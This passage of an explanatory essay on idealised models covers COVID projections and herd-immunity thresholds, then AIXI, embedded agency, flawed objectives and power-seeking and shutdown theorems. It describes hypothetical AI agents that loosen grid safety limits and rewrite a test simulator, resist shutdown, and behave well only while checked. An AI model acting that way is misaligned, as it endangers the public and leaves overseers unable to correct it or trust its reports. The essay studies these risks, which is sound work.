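On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. They simulated infections in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average and that about 0.9 per cent of infected people would die. They projected that if nobody responded to the epidemic, it would infect 81 per cent of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in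 the United States.

The projection was conditional on there being no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, which the paper described as "unlikely". But the paper also used the words "would predict" for the number of deaths, and many readers took the figure as a forecast.

On 25 March, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might stay below 20,000. His new figure was lower because it was based on a lockdown. Report 9 had already projected far fewer deaths under strict measures, so the commentators who accused him of abandoning his earlier prediction were mistaken. The new figure was much closer to a real forecast, but it was too low, as Britain's official death toll passed 40,000 in early June.

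By March 2022 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive COVID-19 test. The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed no control measures, but Britain had locked down several times and vaccinated most adults. The lower total therefore can't refute the projection, though critics sometimes contrast the two figures.

The condition was unrealistic even for a country without a lockdown. In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021), Goolsbee and Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses on either side of borders where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Most people who stayed away apparently did so because they feared infection. A forecast for a country without a lockdown would therefore have needed a model of that fear.

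Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths was not a strict upper bound either. Assuming that people would not change their behaviour overstated the danger, but the figure left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of room.

### Is the herd-immunity threshold 60 or 43 per cent?

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of a population that must be immune before an epidemic starts to shrink. Suppose each patient infects *R* others when nobody is immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each patient infects *R*(1 − *p*) people. This falls below one when

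*p* > 1 − 1/*R*

and for *R* = 2.5 the threshold is 60 per cent.

The formula assumes that people mix uniformly, which is false. In *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity to SARS-CoV-2* (2020), Britton, Ball and Trapman divided a population by age and by social activity. Half the people had a normal level of activity, a quarter had half as much and a quarter had twice as much. With the same *R* of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold fell to about 43 per cent.

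Differences in activity account for most of the change. Very active people are more likely to catch the virus, so an epidemic immunises the people who would have spread it most. If we ignore age and assume that people meet in proportion to their activity, the epidemic stops growing once it has infected about 26 per cent of the least active group, 45 per cent of the middle group and 70 per cent of the most active. This is about 46 per cent of the whole population. Differences between age groups lower that figure a little further.

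The lower figure applies only to immunity acquired through infection. Random vaccination doesn't reach the most active people first, so its threshold is still 60 per cent. An epidemic also doesn't stop at the threshold, because people who are already infectious go on to infect others. With uniform mixing and *R* = 2.5, an uncontrolled epidemic eventually infects about 89 per cent of the population.

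Britton and colleagues presented 43 per cent as an illustration of how variety affects the threshold, and said it wasn't even a best estimate. They had replaced one false assumption but kept others, including that immunity lasts and that the virus doesn't change. In *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon during a largely unmitigated epidemic* (2021), Buss and colleagues estimated from blood donations that the virus had infected 76 per cent of people in Manaus by October 2020. The city still had a severe second wave in January 2021. The estimate may have been too high, but fading immunity and a new variant could also explain the second wave, and neither threshold accounts for them.

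### Right about the mechanism, wrong about the size

All these models were right about an important mechanism. Soot blocks sunlight, untreated outbreaks can grow exponentially, and immunity slows an epidemic. Their estimates of how large the effects would be were much less reliable. Dark Winter's figure was too high as a forecast because its transmission rate never fell. The most alarming predictions for Kuwait were too high because the fires made less soot than expected and the smoke stayed low. We can't say whether Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths was too high, because nobody observed the epidemic it described. The size of a nuclear winter is still in dispute, and projections in Johns Hopkins APL (2023) range from one or two degrees of cooling after a regional war to tens of degrees.

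Misjudging the size of an effect did little harm when the practical conclusion had a wide margin. Report 9 projected that even the best policy short of suppressing the epidemic would require at least eight times as many critical-care beds as Britain could provide. If the true demand had been only a quarter of that, patients would still have needed twice the available beds. The case for more smallpox vaccine also held at a much lower assumed rate of transmission.

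Other conclusions depended on an accurate estimate of the effect's size. Sagan (1983) used nuclear winter to argue for reducing arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put at a small percentage of the weapons that then existed. The mechanism gives good reason to think that fewer burning cities would be safer, but to say how many weapons would be safe, Sagan also needed to know how much soot each fire would produce and how high it would rise. The estimates of these quantities were among the weakest parts of the model.

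## What can be learned from assuming an AI system of unlimited capability?

Modellers of smallpox and nuclear winter could check their assumptions against past outbreaks and oil-well fires, but nobody can do this for an AI system far more capable than any that exists. Some theorists therefore study a system with no limits. Nobody will ever build one, but theorists can often work out exactly what it would do.

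### Solving a problem with infinite computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defends this approach as the "methodology of unbounded analysis". The essay *unbounded analysis* explains it with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a man hidden inside it. He was right about the man, but he also thought he could prove that no arrangement of gears would ever play chess, on the grounds that a player's next move, unlike the next step of a calculation, isn't determined by what came before.

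In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite, because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. The computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there. Still, Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what kind of work a chess program has to do. If nobody can say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then nobody can solve it with limited power either.

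Assuming unlimited capability is useful only if the assumption doesn't remove the problem being studied. Suppose a theorist wants to know how an AI system could build a more capable successor and be sure it will keep the same goals. She might assume that the first system can simulate the second exactly. But a system has to be larger than any system it fully simulates, so this solution works only for successors weaker than their makers, and not for the more capable ones she set out to study. According to *unbounded analysis*, one warning sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write.

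### Hutter's AIXI

The best-known agent with infinite computing power is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives observations and numerical rewards. Before each action, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it sees and rules out those that contradict its observations so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of total future reward, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

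Suppose only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. AIXI gives the shorter one eight times the weight. If the shorter program is right, the left-hand door gives a reward of 1 and the right-hand door gives nothing. If the longer program is right, the right-hand door gives 10 and the left-hand door gives nothing. The expected reward is 8/9 for the left-hand door and 10/9 for the right-hand door, so AIXI opens the right-hand door, even though it assigns a probability of 8/9 to finding nothing there.

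No computer, however fast, could run AIXI, because some of the programs it would have to evaluate never finish and there is no general way to tell which. But AIXI is fully defined, so theorists can prove things about it. For example, its predictions are nearly as good as any computer program's. If another predictor is 100 bits long, AIXI's total score over its whole run is at most about 100 bits worse, on the usual logarithmic scale for scoring predictions.

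The essay calls AIXI a watershed partly because it let people describe a misaligned agent exactly. The agent maximises reward and nothing else, so its builders matter to it only insofar as they affect its rewards. People can see this from the formula without guessing at the agent's psychology.

### An agent inside its own world

AIXI is also a special case because, whatever its speed, it is separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing that happens in the game can change his brain. A real agent is more like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than her world and made of the same materials, and she can alter herself or come to harm.

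Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an agent that modelled its world in every detail would have to include itself, and its model of itself would be as big as the whole agent. So Emmy can't start with a complete list of possible worlds and rule out the wrong ones, as AIXI does, because no list she can hold includes the true world.

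This matters because most guarantees for such reasoning assume that the truth is on the list. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, it is slightly more likely than not that heads or tails leads by at least 20, which would leave the agent more than 3,000 to one in favour of one of two false hypotheses. Later tosses can make it just as sure of the other. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's guarantee about predictions still holds when the true world is missing from the list, but that the existing proofs that it acts well do not.

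Thinking for longer can even make an embedded agent's decisions worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It searches for a proof that taking $5 would pay more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. One claim that would satisfy the search is that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. If the agent in fact takes the $5, the second part is true in formal logic, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, by causing the agent to take the $5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement. With enough time, then, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, whereas it would have taken the $10 if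 it had given up sooner.

Theorists often defend models with unlimited computing power by saying that nobody means to run them, only to understand something that also matters for real systems. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but object that Emmy needs more than approximate answers to Alexei's problem, because she has other problems that he never meets. They also think that the separation between agent and world becomes a worse approximation as AI systems become smarter. If so, the idealised model may not fit real systems better as they improve. A more capable system is closer to AIXI in how well it plans, but it may also be better able to change its own program or the hardware that runs it, and AIXI can't represent either kind of change.

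Other agents cause a similar problem. If AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, no computer program can describe that environment, so the first AIXI's hypotheses do not include it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees which assume the hypotheses include the true environment then no longer apply.

Hutter has since worked on these problems with Wyeth. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that treats its own actions as products of the same rules that produce its observations. The two test it in about the simplest world possible, where every observation repeats the agent's last action. If an adversary chooses the actions, the agent may never become certain of this pattern. A standard correction to its probabilities solves the problem for any world without randomness.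 Wyeth and Hutter add that the agent might never choose such actions itself, so they don't know how well the uncorrected version would do in ordinary worlds.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of another repair, which gives AIXI and the other agents around it access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can reason about agents as powerful as itself, though they say it is unclear how it would handle improving itself. Theorists can therefore make the agent's relation to its world more realistic while leaving its computing power unlimited.

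### A flawed objective, maximised exactly

AIXI's designers would also have to choose its rewards, and they might choose badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. Their idealised agent knows its environment completely and finds the plan that scores highest on its objective. The objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and the designer has to fix it before the agent learns about its environment.

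One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The utility rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. Then it rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent earns an excellent score while putting the city at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

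An agent that took random actions wouldn't do this, because it would be unlikely even to get a change to the software accepted. Marklund and colleagues make this contrast a central assumption. A robot that acts at random falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective. They assume that the second robot's results are far worse on average than the first's, and they call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

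Their Theorem 1 gives the least information that the objective must carry if the agent is to stay above this threshold:

*I*(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ KL(Bern(*V*†) || Bern(*V̄* + *σ̄*/2)) / *α*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r* | How good each outcome really is for the designer, from −1 to 1 |
| *r̂* | The objective that the designer gives the agent |
| *I*(*r*; *r̂*) | The number of bits of information that the objective carries about what the designer really wants |
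| *V*† | The safety threshold, below which the average result counts as catastrophic |
| *V̄* | The average true value of what the agent brings about if its objective carries no information about what the designer wants |
| *σ̄* | The standard deviation of that value, a measure of how much it varies |
| *α* | The greatest expected attainability of any outcome |
| Bern(*x*) | A biased coin that lands heads with probability *x* |

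The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring it about. Its expected attainability is the average of this over all the environments that the agent might turn out to be in. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how different one probability distribution is from another. For two coins it is

KL(Bern(*a*) || Bern(*b*)) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

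Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is safe. An agent with an uninformative objective then ends up with a safe outcome 1 per cent of the time, so *V̄* is 0.01. Let the threshold *V*† be 0.5, so that the designer needs a safe outcome at least half the time. When all values are 0 or 1 the *σ̄*/2 term can be dropped, and the divergence is

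0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

(With the term left in, the general formula gives a weaker bound of about 1.1 bits.)

Now suppose that each outcome has a one in ten chance of being attainable. We can imagine the outcomes sorted at random into ten groups, only one of which the agent can reach. The agent knows which group that is and picks the outcome in it with the highest score. The designer doesn't know, so the objective has to put a safe outcome at the top of each group about half the time. This takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 23 bits in all. If the chance is one in a million, there are a million groups and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

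| Greatest expected attainability | Least information the objective must carry |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.1 | 23 bits |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 million bits |

### Is that a lot of information?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that designing a safe objective would take a prohibitively large amount of information. But 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs. With the same safe share and threshold, the bound would reach one terabyte only if attainability were about three in ten trillion.

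They argue that the real figure would be far higher. In their grid example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Describing one might take terabytes, and the designer would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of them. However, the theorem concerns only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. When one outcome in 100 is safe, that takes fewer than seven bits. It would take terabytes only if hardly any of the possible records were safe.

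This may well be true, because nearly all possible records are meaningless noise. But a designer could rule out noise with a short description if the agent can apply what it learns about one outcome to similar ones. Theorem 1 excludes such generalisation by assuming that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns that a 24-hour blackout is bad has learned nothing about a 25-hour one.

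Theorem 2 partly relaxes the assumption. Marklund and colleagues sort the outcomes into clusters, and the agent knows which outcomes are in each cluster. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that *α* is now the greatest expected attainability of any cluster.

How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes become attainable together. Suppose again that each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and that each cluster contains a million outcomes. If the chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster about 63 per cent of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. If the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable, the chance of reaching any of them is still one in a million,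 and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues find something close to the second case more natural, and infer that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem.

The grid doesn't seem to fit either case exactly. A competent operator can nearly always keep the lights on, so the cluster of outcomes in which they stay on would be highly attainable. But these outcomes differ in value, since in some of them the agent has loosened the safety limits. To meet the theorem's condition, the designer would have to divide the cluster into smaller ones, each of which might be harder to reach. Nobody has measured how people's values group real outcomes, so the true size of the bound is unknown.

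Both theorems also assume that the value of outcomes is independent of what the agent can attain. Engineers work to make this false by fitting protective relays and keeping spare transformers, so that disasters are hard to cause and recovery is easy. An agent powerful enough to get around every safeguard would undo some of this work, but a weaker one might not.

### How much optimisation is too much?

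An agent can do better by maximising a flawed objective less thoroughly. In Theorem 3, Marklund and colleagues start with an agent that chooses at random among the best plans available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. They then shift it gradually towards plans that score well on the objective, with a number *λ* for the strength of the pressure to optimise. They prove that, however little information the objective may carry, there is some objective and some positive *λ* for which the agent does better than its starting point. The only condition is that some of the initial plans sometimes turn out better than others.

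Suppose the grid agent has 1,000 plans. Half are good, with a score and true value of 1. Another 499 are useless, with a score and true value of 0. The last plan rewrites the simulator, which earns a score of 5 but has a true value of −1. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of *λ* times its score, the rule that Marklund and colleagues derive.

| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Chance that the agent rewrites the simulator | Average true value |
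|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2.7% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 84% | −0.70 |
| 3 | 99.7% | −0.99 |

A little pressure improves the result because the good plans outnumber the bad one by 500 to one. As the pressure increases, the bad plan's higher score outweighs its rarity, and the result collapses at a pressure between 1 and 2.

The utility couldn't use this theorem to find the safe range, because it shows only that a suitable objective and *λ* exist. If rewriting the simulator earned a score of 10 instead of 5, an agent with a *λ* of 1 would have an average value of −0.87 rather than 0.60. To know where to stop, the utility would have to know how well the worst loophole scores, and if it knew about the loophole, it could close it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, also argue that developers can't locate this breaking point in advance, and conclude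 that there should be a limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems.

Maier and colleagues also explain why real training doesn't produce the exact maximiser of Theorem 1. The model may be too small to represent the best possible behaviour. The training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before finding even the best solution for that sample. A trained system therefore almost certainly falls short of its objective in some situations.

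In Theorem 3, an agent that doesn't fully optimise stays close to harmless, uninformed behaviour. An imperfectly trained system may instead pursue the wrong thing competently, so the theorem shouldn't reassure us about such systems. Maier and colleagues give the example of a program trained to recognise insects in photographs, which can fail when the background is unusual because it has learned to associate insects with leaves. Its errors are systematic, and more training on similar photographs won't necessarily remove them.

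Today's systems also aren't clear examples of the agent Marklund and colleagues describe. Developers often train a system for a limited time, keep it close to an earlier version, and stop changing it before release. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything once it is in use, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were. They also suggest letting people correct the objective while the agent is working. Their theorems don't cover such corrections, which could greatly reduce what the designer has to specify at the start. For example, the utility's engineers might notice the loosened safety limits before anything failed.

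### What tests of real systems found

For some steps of a threat, modellers don't have to assume unlimited capability, because researchers can measure what AI systems can do now.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of practical biology that could be misused. They divided 153 novices into two groups, one with access to AI models and one with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. A threat model in which the AI gives perfect help and the novice follows it perfectly would have predicted that everyone in the AI group would succeed.

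The result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The percentages correspond to about four successful people in one group and five in the other, so the trial is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a fifth of its unaided level or nearly tripling it. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better instruction. But part of the difficulty was probably the novices' lack of manual skill, which a more capable model would not necessarily overcome. If an AI system has to rely on a novice to do the physical work, the novice's skill limits what it can achieve, even if its knowledge is unlimited.

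In computer security an AI model can carry out the steps itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a practice network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 a model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in a later test that year 6 of 10 runs succeeded. If the steps were independent and equally hard, as in the earlier 32-step calculation, the success rate at each step would have risen from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. The assumption of a perfect attacker was already much closer to the truth here than in the biology trial, and it became more accurate within the year.

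These figures are rough too. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. Tests on a practice network also don't measure how often a model would get past a real company's staff if they were looking for it. But better tools or more attempts might improve the result, so a model's test score is closer to a lower bound on its abilities than to an upper bound.

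A modeller who wants a forecast for the next year should begin with the measured rates and ask how fast they are changing. The assumption of unlimited capability is more useful for planning a defence that must last decades, because measured rates may soon be out of date.

### Which conclusions hold below the limit?

Impossibility proofs, such as Shannon's proof of the one-time pad's secrecy, carry over best to real systems. If no program could solve a problem even with infinite computing power, no real program can solve it. This reasoning applies to the best that any program could do. A particular agent can do worse with more time to think, as the agent choosing between $5 and $10 did when it searched longer.

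Conclusions about the value of a better objective also hold for limited systems, at least in direction. In the grid example, changing the utility to rule out the plan that rewrites the simulator raises the average true value at every level of optimisation pressure. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.73 at a *λ* of 1, and from −0.70 to 0.88 at a *λ* of 2. The benefit is very small when the agent hardly optimises, so someone who tested only weak systems would underestimate how much the flaw in the objective matters.

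When capability is limited, increasing it doesn't always make a flawed objective more dangerous. As *λ* rose from 0 to 0.75, the average result improved, although the agent had already become more likely to rewrite the simulator. A company that tracked only the average would see results improve until the peak had passed, so it should also count how often its system exploits a flaw.

Marklund and colleagues note that, even with unlimited capability, an agent that maximises a flawed objective would typically do far less harm than one that deliberately maximises the opposite of what the designer wants. Their model therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the harm a capable system could do in the hands of someone malicious.

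None of these models predicts when a real system will reach a given capability. Shannon's search tree showed in 1950 that a machine could in principle play perfect chess, but nobody could have worked out from it that no machine would beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

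## Do theorems about perfectly rational agents predict what AI systems do?

Marklund and colleagues gave their agent a flawed objective and asked how much harm it would do. Other theorists ask what a capable agent would do regardless of its objective. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends. An AI system will do better at fetching coffee, proving a theorem or running an electricity grid if nobody switches it off, so it might resist shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made the idea prominent. They and others also identified resources, information and unchanged goals as useful means, and most of these count as power in a broad sense.

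Since 2019 theorists have turned the idea into several theorems. The agents in these theorems choose perfectly or almost perfectly, and most of the theorems treat the agent's goal as randomly drawn. Real AI systems make mistakes, and developers train them towards particular goals. How well the theorems predict real behaviour depends on which of these two idealisations the results require.

### Most goals favour staying on

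*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward in each. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can beat on those rewards. In the results about shutdown, it maximises its average reward over an endless future, and that average depends on where it ends up.

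For example, an agent running the grid could end up permanently in any of four states: off, or running the grid in normal, economy or test mode. If the rewards for these states are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are 24 possible reward functions. Being off gets the highest reward in only six of them, and an agent with any of the other 18 avoids shutdown. If there were 999 alternatives to being off, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99.9 per cent of the possible reward orders.

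Turner and colleagues prove a similar but more general result, and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, whereas a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of different outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them are nothing like the game's score.

"Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions this way, since designers usually try to specify a good one, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise.

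Later work has largely removed the assumption of optimality. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to policies within a fixed margin of optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider a wider range of decision procedures, including some that choose partly at random. They find that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. Retargetability roughly means that moving the rewards around can redirect the agent's choices.

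This is a good example of robustness analysis, and it suggests that perfect rationality isn't essential to the result. But the theorems all rely on counting rearrangements, so their agreement is no evidence that training produces a typical rearrangement.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values doesn't tell us much about how it will behave, a problem it calls "motivational inertness". A nurse would harm her patients if the values she places on their recovery and their death were swapped, but nobody concludes from this that she is likely to harm them. The objection is persuasive when we have independent evidence about an agent's values, as we do with the nurse. It is weaker when we know almost nothing about them, and how much developers know about their systems' goals is disputed.

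### Goals that training leaves open

We can learn something about a system's goals from its training, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to take this into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fitted this training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

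Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose its goal gives a one-time reward of 5 for shutting down, or 0.4 per step, indefinitely, for monitoring the grid. Suppose the agent also values a reward 10 per cent less for each step it must wait. Monitoring is then worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.4 and monitoring is worth 50, so the agent carries on. Neither state occurred in training, so both goals fit the training equally well.

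If the agent can reach *n* states that are enough like monitoring, we can make *n* different swaps. Every goal that favours shutdown then has *n* partners that oppose it, and at least

*n*/(*n* + 1)

of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states this is 90 per cent.

To turn a share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set at random. They also assume that the agent has learned a goal, that it gives enough weight to future rewards, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They list these as simplifying assumptions and would like others to relax them.

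*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the assumption that goals are chosen at random. It gives the example of a person who comes across somebody's unattended albino snake. She could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Although the situation is new to her, it would be absurd to treat these options as equally likely, because she has learned that stealing is wrong and that snakes can be dangerous. Thorstad argues that today's AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases, so a system that has learned to honour requests in familiar situations will probably honour a shutdown request in an unfamiliar one.

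Thorstad is right about the random choice, and without it we cannot use *n*/(*n* + 1) to judge how likely a real system is to resist. One reply draws on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which argues that a system with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer only while it expects them to penalise it for doing otherwise. Such a system would behave well throughout training, and training would reinforce its goals. "Honour shutdown requests" and "honour shutdown requests while someone is checking" would then fit the training equally well, as the two goals did in CoinRun. Thorstad relies on a system's ability to recognise the relevant features of a new situation, but that ability would also help it recognise when nobody is checking.

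This reply no longer relies on the theorem. It assumes that training does not rule out one particular dangerous goal, not that every goal is equally likely, and someone would have to show how often training leads to that goal.

### An agent that can reach its own off button

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem does not require the agent's goal to be random. As Thorstad presents it, an agent with a shutdown button can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't change with the menu of options, and that it would rather have a higher chance of a result it prefers. He also assumes that it plans by working backwards from its own future choices, and that it is indifferent to shifts of probability between prospects it likes equally. The last assumption is that the agent cares about the results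 of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

An agent like this reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without shutdown, and reliably presses the button if it prefers shutdown. Suppose the grid agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4. The first column of values below shows its average result from each action. Preventing the button press gives the highest average, 9.4.

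| Action | Chance of shutdown | Average value before a request | Average value after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Prevent the pressing | 10% | 9.4 | −0.5 |
| Press the button | 90% | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the engineer's request. He compares the agent to his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when asked. An engineer who urgently asks an AI system to shut down gives it evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. In the last column, the grid agent now believes there is a 10 per cent chance that staying on will lead to a blackout worth −100. Staying on is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the agent presses the button itself. It would do so for any chance of a blackout above about 5.5 per cent.

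Thornley's theorem still holds in this example, but the request has moved the agent from the case where it prevents anyone from pressing the button to the case where it presses the button itself. Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind disobeying a request, which contradicts Thornley's assumption that the agent does not care about interfering with the button.

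Both points depend on the agent caring about what people want, or at least about blackouts. If the grid agent cares only about how many hours it runs, it learns from the request that someone is about to interrupt it, and it still prefers to prevent the button press. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI system acts for a person whose preferences it has to learn. Such a system learns the most from a request. A system that is certain of its objective can learn from the request that its plan will fail, but not that the objective is wrong.

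Thorstad accepts that defenders of the theorem could assume that agents are indifferent to human preferences, but says they would have to argue for that assumption. Thornley does argue that it would be hard to create agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what we want without ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him.

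The theorem has been more useful to engineers than to forecasters, because engineers can use it to identify which assumptions they would have to break. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple grid world, the agents learned to choose at random between letting the run end early and pressing a button that delayed the end, and to collect as many coins as they could in either case. Thorstad objects that such an agent collects fewer coins on average than one that always delays the end. That loss might be acceptable if resistance to shutdown is likely, so designers still need a forecast of how likely it is, which the theorem can't provide.

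### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

These theorems make fairly specific assumptions about rewards or about the agent's situation. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and ends at one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

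The agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own fixed ranking of outcomes. Tarsney represents ignorance about that ranking by drawing the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions.

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes makes no difference to how likely a utility function is.
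- It is regular, so it rules out no range of utility functions in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so the chance that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or follow any particular distribution. He calls an agent whose utility function is drawn this way a "random agent".

Tarsney proves in Proposition 1 that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. Suppose one position leads to A for certain and another lets the agent choose between A and B. Ignoring ties, half of random agents prefer B and choose the second position. The other half prefer A, which they can get from either position, so they choose between the positions at random. Three quarters of random agents therefore choose the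 second position, but the half who prefer A would give up nothing to get the extra option.

Proposition 2 has a stronger assumption and a stronger conclusion. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might extend the set in this way by making the agent more successful at anything it tries. Since the larger set is strictly better for the agent, the agent would also accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

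Tarsney applies these results to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, the one over what happens without it. If it survives, it can do nothing and get that same lottery, or do something else. He admits that this involves some idealisation, and it might fail for the grid agent. If the engineers would install a better system after shutting the agent down, it might not be able to get the same result by staying on and doing nothing. If it can't, the lotteries available if it survives don't include the one it gets if it doesn't, so neither proposition applies.

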